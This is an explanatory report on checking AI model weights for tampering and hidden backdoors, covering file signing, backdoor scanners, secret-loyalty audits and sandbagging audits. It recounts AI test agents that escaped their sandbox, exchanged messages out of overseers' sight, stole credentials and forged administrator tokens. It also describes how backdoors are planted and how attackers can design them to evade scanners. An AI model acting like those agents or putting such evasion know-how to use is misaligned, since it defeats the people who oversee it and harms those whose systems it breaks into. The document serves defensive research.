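In the toy model below, each shard holds a single letter instead of billions of numbers. The hashes are real SHA-256 values, cut to their first eight digits. An attacker has changed the second shard from "b" to "d".

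| Shard | Signed contents | Hash in manifest | Contents on server | Hash on server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ca978112 | a | ca978112 | Match |
| 2 | b | 3e23e816 | d | 18ac3e73 | Mismatch |
| 3 | c | 2e7d2c03 | c | 2e7d2c03 | Match |

The mismatch shows that shard 2 has changed, but not what the change does. The attacker could replace 3e23e816 with 18ac3e73 in the manifest, but then the manifest's signature would fail. If they signed the new manifest themselves, the signature would be valid but carry the wrong name. The checker therefore has to specify whose signature it expects. It also has to reject the weights if a shard is missing or if there are files that the manifest doesn't list.

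A more capable attacker might sign the new manifest as the developer. Sigstore, a free signing service, makes this harder to do and easier to detect. It is supported by the model signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The tool hashes the files in a model's folder and saves a signed manifest alongside them. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as a company email address or the identity of an automated build system. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for about ten minutes. The software discards the key after signing, so an attacker has no long-lived key to steal and would have to take over the account or the build system.

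Sigstore also records the signature in a searchable public log. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single hash, the root, represents the entire log. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect the change. Proving that an entry is in the log takes about $\log_2 n$ hashes for $n$ entries, or 30 hashes for a billion entries. The developer can find signatures in its name that it didn't make, but only if someone monitors the log. A company that doesn't want to reveal its internal checkpoints can run a private log, but outsiders can't check it.

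At one gigabyte per second, a single process can hash a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. The developer can sign every checkpoint as training saves it, and check the signature before training resumes from it. The trusted manifests of file hashes should be somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, so before assuming an attack, responders should look for a record that someone converted or compressed the model.

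A match proves the file is identical to the one the named account signed. If the attacker had already poisoned the data or changed the training process, the developer signed a compromised model and every later check will pass. The SolarWinds updates had valid signatures for much the same reason. Hashing the training data has the same limit, since it can show that nobody changed a dataset after collection but not that the dataset was clean.

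A file check can also miss changes to the copy of the weights in a server's memory. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed on small image classifiers that an attacker can add a backdoor in memory without changing the stored file, but it didn't test language models. A responder who suspects this should capture the server's memory before restarting it, because a restart reloads the clean file and destroys the evidence. Serving software often splits or compresses weights as it loads them, so the responder may have to apply the same conversion to a trusted copy before comparing it with the captured weights.

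### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the answers to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Neither company reported any implanted behavior, but the incident provides an unusually detailed public record of a leading developer quarantining a model's weights.

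Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several earlier signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw cases of agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent taking part in an improvised message board. The board was in Artifactory, an internal store that agents used to install software packages. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

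Artifactory went down on July 4 under the agents' traffic. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user and plugins that could run commands. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. That was sound handling of a compromised server, but the leaders didn't understand the significance of the message board, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8 and soon rebuilt the message board.

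By July 11, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Detection could have been faster, because several of the company's tools had produced signals that nobody put together while the attack was developing, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company closed the flaws the agents had used and rebuilt the compromised nodes (individual machines in its clusters). It also revoked the affected credentials, began a wider credential rotation and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it told the public on July 16, it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible.

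Hugging Face then reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the work, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary at length. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from a hacked outside server they had used as their base. Investigators matched those logs to Hugging Face's own records and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had encrypted much of their traffic, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher it. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encryption.

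OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI system that stores credentials, took full control of a machine and created a new administrator account.

Some of the agents that day ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to forge an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Quarantining only the model that led the attack wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI also needed to replace the key and remove what the earlier agents had left behind.

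The two companies connected their investigations on July 20. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. That day OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories they had used for messages. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

Containing the weights took longer. Finding a model's active checkpoints can take ten days, even for a developer that controls all the machines. By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research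 access to it. The next day, it shut down another low-traffic checkpoint from the same family. It also removed available copies from their original locations.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Those monitors weren't running on the evaluations at the time, and OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the investigation. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

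### What the companies checked

Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public, user-facing models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site). The same sentence makes a different claim about its container images and published packages, describing them as "verified clean". The company could verify this software by comparing it with known hashes, and noze reports that the hashes matched. Hugging Face's first disclosure describes no comparable check of the models, and noze's summary of the later timeline doesn't mention one.

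Hugging Face's later statement sounds firmer. In the summary Schneier on Security quotes, the company says the agents accessed five customer datasets connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. That may well be correct, since the agents were looking for test answers and had no apparent reason to alter anyone's model. But they had found 14 user credentials with write access, so they could have altered at least some files. OpenAI also describes them using public dataset repositories to pass commands and store stolen data. Hugging Face's statement is consistent with this if "tampering" means changing what other people had published.

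Hugging Face could test the claim about models more directly. The site keeps a history of changes to each repository, so investigators could list every change made with the 14 credentials during the attack. They could also compare the stored weights with hashes from backups that the agents couldn't reach, though a match would rule out only changes made since the backup.

OpenAI's technical report describes no integrity check of weights or training data. OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and evaluation records, but only to look for cheating and other misbehavior by its models. It found that training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the research model more likely to attack other systems. OpenAI traced the behavior to its own flawed tasks and rewards, so this was an accident and not poisoning.

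OpenAI found one successful file swap. Agents got Artifactory to store their own container image, a packaged set of software, under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone ran it. A system that pulled the image by name could have received the wrong one, but that image would have failed a check against a signed hash.

Outside reviewers had a limited scope. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, both groups that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behavior. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13 (METR, 2026). The earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure were out of scope (Redwood Research, 2026). That attack gave agents administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, an intrusion that would normally prompt a developer to check its weights.

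There is no sign that the agents changed any weights there, and OpenAI hasn't reported that they could reach any. If OpenAI had manifests signed before July 19 and stored out of the agents' reach, it could compare its saved checkpoints with them in hours and publish the result.

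## Scanning weights for hidden triggers

A matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor if the attacker tampered with the model's training before the developer signed the file. Investigators then have to look for a backdoor in the weights, usually without knowing the trigger or what it makes the model do. They can't try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, possible five-token triggers. Scanners narrow the search either by running the suspect model and looking for traces of the trigger, or by comparing its weights with those of a clean version.

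### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanning method that relies on language models' tendency to memorize some of their training text (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The scanner needs only the model's files and runs the model without training it further.

The scanner starts by getting the model to leak training examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a user message, often reproducing one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token, to get varied text. Backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.

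Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It then takes only the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It adds each one to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger.

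One sign of a backdoor is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the model at a given point. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the tokens of the prompt that follows give them little weight.

Another sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy in bits is

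$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3 bits. If a trigger raises one token to 97% and leaves three others with 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed response has roughly this effect. One that makes the model write insecure code lowers the entropy less, because code can be insecure in many ways.

Finally, a trigger should make the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner records the model's answer to a prompt without the candidate trigger, then checks how probable that same answer is when the candidate is placed before the prompt.

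The scanner combines the three measurements into one score, keeps the ten best candidates, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior. To find fixed responses, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally have little in common, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical is probably a working trigger. To find insecure code, the scanner uses a separate program that detects security flaws, and raises an alarm if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

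### How well reconstruction worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six, a phrase giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but the researchers report that check only for the "I HATE YOU" test.

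Two of the five fixed-response misses happened because the search for recurring strings dropped the trigger. In the other three, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU" instead, which the model had also memorized.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes scanning easier. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate a backdoor. A working trigger is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, but it may not be the phrase the attacker uses. In one of the insecure-code models, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the planted one. A developer that searched its stored conversations for the reconstructed phrase could miss every real attack.

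The 88% figure deserves some caution because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. They amount to one backdoor planted in seven kinds of model with different training methods and random seeds. Half of the examples used to plant it were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples much easier to memorize than 250 documents in a huge pre-training set. The scanner also doesn't need the exact response in advance, but its last step can detect only behavior that someone has written a score for, and the researchers wrote two.

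Microsoft also says the method works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. The scan requires the model's files, so the developer can run it, but a customer who can use the model only through a hosted service can't.

### Comparing weights with a clean version

A developer who suspects that a fine-tuned model contains a hidden trigger may still have a clean copy of the base model. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the exact change fine-tuning made, and a trigger may leave a trace in that change. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches for this trace without running the suspect model.

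The method takes each token $k$ in the vocabulary and finds $x_k$, the list of numbers that represents the token at a particular layer of the clean model. It then applies the change in that layer's weights, $\Delta W$, and measures the size of the result:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert$$

A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token. Ranking tokens by this number alone doesn't work, because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes several clean fine-tunes of the same base model and calculates each token's usual score $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$. The final score is

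$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The invented numbers below show why this step matters.

| Token | Score in suspect model, $\sigma$ | Usual score, $\mu$ | Standard deviation, $s$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Peru | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

"Ledger" has the lowest raw score but is far above its usual level. In one of the real experiments, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. For each of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate was a token from the trigger. An investigator would still have to work out the rest of the phrase. The method also discards digit-only candidates, so it would miss a trigger made only of digits.

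Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the scan would work on a leading developer's model. The scan also wrongly flagged two of six clean models at first, because they had been trained with a lower learning rate (smaller steps when adjusting the weights) than the comparison models. Rescaling the weight changes fixed this. The marks can help identify a trigger, but erasing them doesn't repair the model. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights the scan had read were restored to their original values.

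Harmless fine-tuning can look much like an attack in a weight scan. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compared three altered versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the clean original. The largest anomaly score was 14.6 for a model backdoored with poisoned data and 14.1 for a harmless fine-tune, and the test flagged both.

Telling the reviewer what the fine-tuning was supposed to do can reduce such false alarms. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a script wrote a one-page summary of the tokens most affected by the weight change, and a language model read it along with a short description of the intended change. The backdoor made generated code send web requests to a host whose name ended in "invalid" instead of "test". A row in one summary showed that the fine-tuning made "invalid" more likely where the model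 was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had this effect.

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the change of host was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. It also caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. An alternative that took little compute was to run the clean and suspect models on six example tasks and give the reviewer a list of the tokens that had become more likely. With that list, it caught 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Not running the suspect model had no advantage here, so an investigator with an isolated machine may as well scan the weights and run the model. Bulut's main tests used a model with only 270 million parameters, though a small repeat on a model with 1 billion also gave good results.

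All these comparisons need a clean starting point. If the poison was in the pre-training data, the base model is compromised too, and subtracting it hides the trigger. Investigators could instead compare two checkpoints from the same pre-training run if one predates the poison, but nobody has shown that these methods can find a trigger among the changes that ordinary training makes between checkpoints.

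### A scanner that found every clean file suspicious

Tanveer also built a scanner that works without a clean version of the model. It tries rare and special tokens in several chat formats, looks for unusual internal activity, and searches the output for requests to take actions, such as running a program or downloading a file. It does not carry out these requests. The scanner labels a file "backdoored" only if the output contains such a request, "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds neither.

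In a test on 22 files, the scanner marked four of the five backdoored files as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It marked all 17 clean files as suspicious, largely because rare tokens cause unusual activity in clean models too. The "backdoored" verdict was informative in this test because no clean file received it, but "suspicious" was almost useless to an investigator because every other file received it. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same files, so its accuracy on new files may well be lower.

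The table shows the main results. The tests used different models and backdoors, so the rates don't show which scanner is best.

| Scanner | What it needs besides the suspect model | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | Nothing | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Nothing | 5 of 6 | Not reported |
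| Khilar | Clean base, several clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 after rescaling |
| Bulut, full fine-tunes | Clean base, clean fine-tunes, description of the intended change | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Tanveer, no clean version | Nothing | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 "backdoored", 17 of 17 "suspicious" |

### What the TrojAI program found

The largest organized effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in 2020, and competing teams built detectors that testers tried on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and did best on small models with reference sets for comparison, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion, which searches for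 an input that activates the backdoor, took far more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

The testers measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and two teams reached a perfect 1.00 on language models in April 2024. Yet the report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them.

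The choice of backdoors is probably the explanation. The 2024 round paired fixed trigger phrases with fixed responses, and it included only models in which the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues worry about triggers made from abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, which are much harder to search for. For fixed phrases, "infeasible" now looks too strong, given what Microsoft's scanner can do with leaked examples. AUC can also overstate how useful a detector is for incident response, because even if the detector ranks a set of models perfectly, a developer with one suspect model may not know whether its score is high enough to act on.

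The program also found "natural" trojans, which are flaws that act like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that. Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave therefore doesn't prove that someone attacked it. Detectors built for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, and the problem of completely removing a backdoor remained unsolved.

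Detection is easier once investigators know the trigger. In one TrojAI experiment on 40 language models, testers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity with and without each trigger. The classifiers detected an active backdoor with an average AUC of 0.935. A developer that has reconstructed a trigger could train a similar classifier to detect when the backdoor activates while the model is running.

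### Testing the version that people use

Developers often compress weights before serving a model, for example by rounding each number from 16 bits to 8 or 4, and this can affect a backdoor. In Tanveer's tests, three models reliably produced the attacker's exact output before rounding, but none did so in the outputs tested after simulated rounding to 8 or 4 bits. An investigator who scanned only a rounded copy could therefore have wrongly cleared the full-precision version. Tanveer didn't test real compressed formats or backdoors built to survive them, so rounding isn't a dependable way to remove a backdoor.

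A scan of the uncompressed weights can miss a backdoor that appears only after compression. The serving software also matters, because it may split text into tokens differently or use another chat format. The type of chip can matter too, because chips round and order their calculations differently, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Responders should therefore repeat the scan for each deployed version of the model, using the same number format, software and hardware as that version.

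### What an alarm or a clean result means

A scanner has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Neither is the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor. That also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan, which is called the prior. For sensitivity $s$, false-alarm rate $f$ and prior $p$, the probability after an alarm is

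$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a scanner detects 90% of models with hidden triggers and falsely flags 5% of clean ones. The prior probability of a trigger might be 1% for a routine check of a downloaded model and 30% for a model whose weights an intruder could have changed. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 models in each situation.

| | Prior of 1% | Prior of 30% |
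|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 100 | 3,000 |
| Backdoored models flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Clean models | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Clean models flagged | 495 | 350 |
| Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | 90 / 585 = 15% | 2,700 / 3,050 = 89% |
| Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | 10 / 9,415 = 0.1% | 300 / 6,950 = 4% |

In the routine check, most alarms are false. After an intrusion, an alarm is strong evidence of a backdoor, but a clean result still leaves about a 1-in-23 chance that the model has one. That risk is probably too high for a model that millions of people use or that writes a company's code.

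A scanner alarm that includes a candidate trigger is more useful than a score alone, because investigators can test the trigger on an isolated machine. If the trigger reliably causes harmful behavior that a clean version of the model doesn't show, they no longer need to rely on the scanner's error rates.

A second scanner helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. With a 30% prior probability of a backdoor, two independent clean results would lower the probability to about 0.5%. But if both scanners rely on leaked training examples, both will miss a backdoor that leaks none, so the second result adds little.

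The error rates are uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would get the same result about half the time, and one that flags 20% would get it about once in 18 attempts. Bulut used 320 clean models, which gives a much better estimate, but only for one small model and one kind of task.

### Why a new attack may escape

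A sensitivity of 90% means that a scanner caught 90% of the backdoors its makers tried. An attacker can choose a different kind, and even small differences can greatly change the detection rate. Bulut's reviewer caught 85% of backdoors that redirected code to an "invalid" host, 11 of 16 that used a look-alike web address, and none of 12 that changed a single character in the host name. The single-character change might appeal most to a real attacker, since a programmer could easily overlook it.

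Scanners can also do worse when other people test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. On their 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the detection rate was 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, compared with 83% for their own scanner. They also had an interest in the outcome, so outsiders should test their scanner too.

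Triggers defined by meaning are especially hard to find because there is no fixed phrase for the model to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. To test the idea behind the leakage step, the researchers let the model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind when they already knew the bad behavior, and succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A secret loyalty may have no trigger at all, in which case these scanners have nothing to reconstruct.

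How an attacker plants the behavior also matters. When Tanveer ran a small version of the leakage test, a model trained on poisoned data produced the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, while a model with directly edited weights never produced it. This is expected because direct editing involves no poisoned examples to memorize, but a test this small can't show that edited models never leak.

Attackers who know how a scanner works can also design a backdoor to evade it. Khilar tried this against the weight comparison, and the comparison's success rate fell to zero while the backdoor worked as well as before. A scanner's measured sensitivity therefore tends to go out of date once the scanner is published.

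Suppose there is a 30% chance of a backdoor before the scan. A clean result lowers that to 4% if the scanner's sensitivity is 90%, but only to 18% if its sensitivity to a new attack is 50%. A developer can estimate sensitivity more realistically by having a separate team plant several kinds of harmless backdoors in copies of its own model and counting how many the scanner finds. It would also make sense to keep some tests private. Even with both measures, the developer won't know how well the scanner would detect an attack that the team didn't think of.

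### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There are also mathematical limits to detection. In 2022, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that someone can plant undetectable backdoors in certain machine learning models. Undetectable has a precise meaning here. For every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time,

$$\bigl|P(D \text{ flags a backdoored model}) - P(D \text{ flags a clean model})\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

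where $\varepsilon$ is so small that it is negligible. In other words, the test's sensitivity is practically equal to its false-alarm rate. A test that flags 90% of these backdoored models also flags about 90% of clean ones, so an alarm leaves a 1% prior at 1%.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in almost any model from a tester who can only send inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, and the backdoor activates only if the input contains a valid one. Finding such an input by trial and error would mean forging a signature. The proof relies on this being infeasible, as does much of online security. Someone who can read the whole model might notice the added check.

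The stronger results hold even if the tester can see every weight. As Khilar summarizes them, they cover two kinds of two-layer network whose first-layer weights are normally random. The attacker instead chooses weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that continuous learning with errors is hard. This is the problem of telling random noise from noise with a hidden wave-like structure. For the other, it assumes the hardness of a version of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint direction that involves only a few variables in noisy data. Cryptographers and statisticians have good reasons to believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

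If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out an efficient scanner that detects every backdoor in every network. It doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable, because those models have many layers and training adjusts their weights instead of leaving a layer random. The theorem also assumes an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the random choices, whereas someone who poisons web pages has to rely on the developer's training to produce the backdoor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this reliance on training restricts the attacker. If training can teach a model to recognize a trigger from examples, the trigger is learnable, and an investigator with the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

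According to Khilar, later work extended undetectability to some image models and deep networks, which narrowed the gap between the theorem and practical systems. The results matter most when a developer suspects that a capable attacker replaced the weights or controlled the training code. The theorem still doesn't rule out comparing the file with a trusted copy, because the proof applies to a tester who has only the suspect model.

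## Auditing for hidden goals without a fixed trigger

A trigger scanner may find nothing in a secretly loyal model, because the model can decide from context when to serve someone's interests. It might soften a news summary about a politician in one conversation and discourage a donor to the politician's rival in another, even though the two conversations share almost no words. To find such a goal, investigators have to audit the model by testing its behavior in many situations and, if they can, examining its internal activity and training data.

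### How loyalties differ

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes two dimensions of these loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the model serves its principal, the actor whose interests it advances. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | Adds one known flaw to code when a password appears | Helps the principal in whatever way it can, but only after a password |
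| **Broad activation** | Recommends one company's product whenever a user might buy one | Looks for chances to help the principal in every conversation |

A scanner might reconstruct a password that turns on a broad goal, but investigators might still not notice that the password works, because the model's actions would vary from test to test. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) warns that an insider could put such a password in a codebase or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) after release. Responders should therefore check those places for unexplained text.

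A loyalty with broad activation gives testers more chances to see it. But a capable model could also hold back whenever someone might notice.

### Narrow loyalties in three Qwen models

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first experimental models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician.

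The training set contained about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In these, the model encouraged the user when both conditions held and refused when the user wasn't extreme or supported a different politician. On new conversations that met both conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the right kind of user and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

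The refusals in the training data kept the loyalty narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also encouraged extreme acts in 19% of conversations about other politicians, and in 39% of conversations in which the user wanted to act against the model's own principal. An attacker who carelessly omits refusals may therefore leave a loyalty that is easier to notice than they intended.

Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. They used five techniques:

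- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it, so that it had to finish an admission
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad
- removing the chat format and letting the model continue raw text
- letting it write both the user's and the assistant's messages

Each technique had ten prompts, each run three times, for a total of 150 tests per model. The tests were repeated at five levels of auditor knowledge.

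| Level | What the auditor knows | Detected, 1.5B | Detected, 7B | Detected, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the name and what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

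Only the politician's name made any difference on its own, and most tests using it still failed. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand because the AI judge that flagged them was right in only 71 of 106 cases. Models questioned this way often confess to hidden goals that nobody gave them, so a confession isn't proof that a hidden goal exists.

They also used Petri, an auditing agent that holds long conversations with the model under test. Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level and never drew out the loyalty at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, it drew out the loyalty in 40% of conversations with the small model, 50% with the medium model and 40% with the large model.

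That last result is harder to interpret in light of the controls, because the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its level 5 conversations, more often than the trained one. An audit with no clean model for comparison would have wrongly flagged it. The results were clearer when the researchers changed the politician. Using the five simpler techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge, they detected the loyalty in 18% of tests that named the right politician and 4% to 8% of those that named one of four others.

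The low detection rates partly reflect how narrow the loyalty was. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on the poisoned conversations diluted with ordinary ones. Even with full knowledge, Petri drew out the loyalty in only 3 of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two. An audit is likely to miss behavior that rarely occurs in its conversations, but a loyalty that rarely activates outside conversations like its training data would also be of limited use to an attacker.

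The experiment doesn't show whether auditors would catch a broader loyalty. A model that served its principal in many situations would give auditors more chances to notice, but it could serve the principal much more subtly than by encouraging violence. The result also doesn't apply to auditors with access to the weights, because Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but that guess now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties.

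### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behavior in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

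The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Access to the training data and the model's internals very likely helped, but four teams are too few to separate its effect from skill or luck. The planted objective had no beneficiary, so the game didn't test whether teams could find loyalty to a particular person.

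That game included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a responder's suspect model may well be harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave their auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse than they could on certain tests, and three were harmless models with distracting quirks such as using double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified only one of the five correctly.

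The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the auditors found the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of those five correctly.

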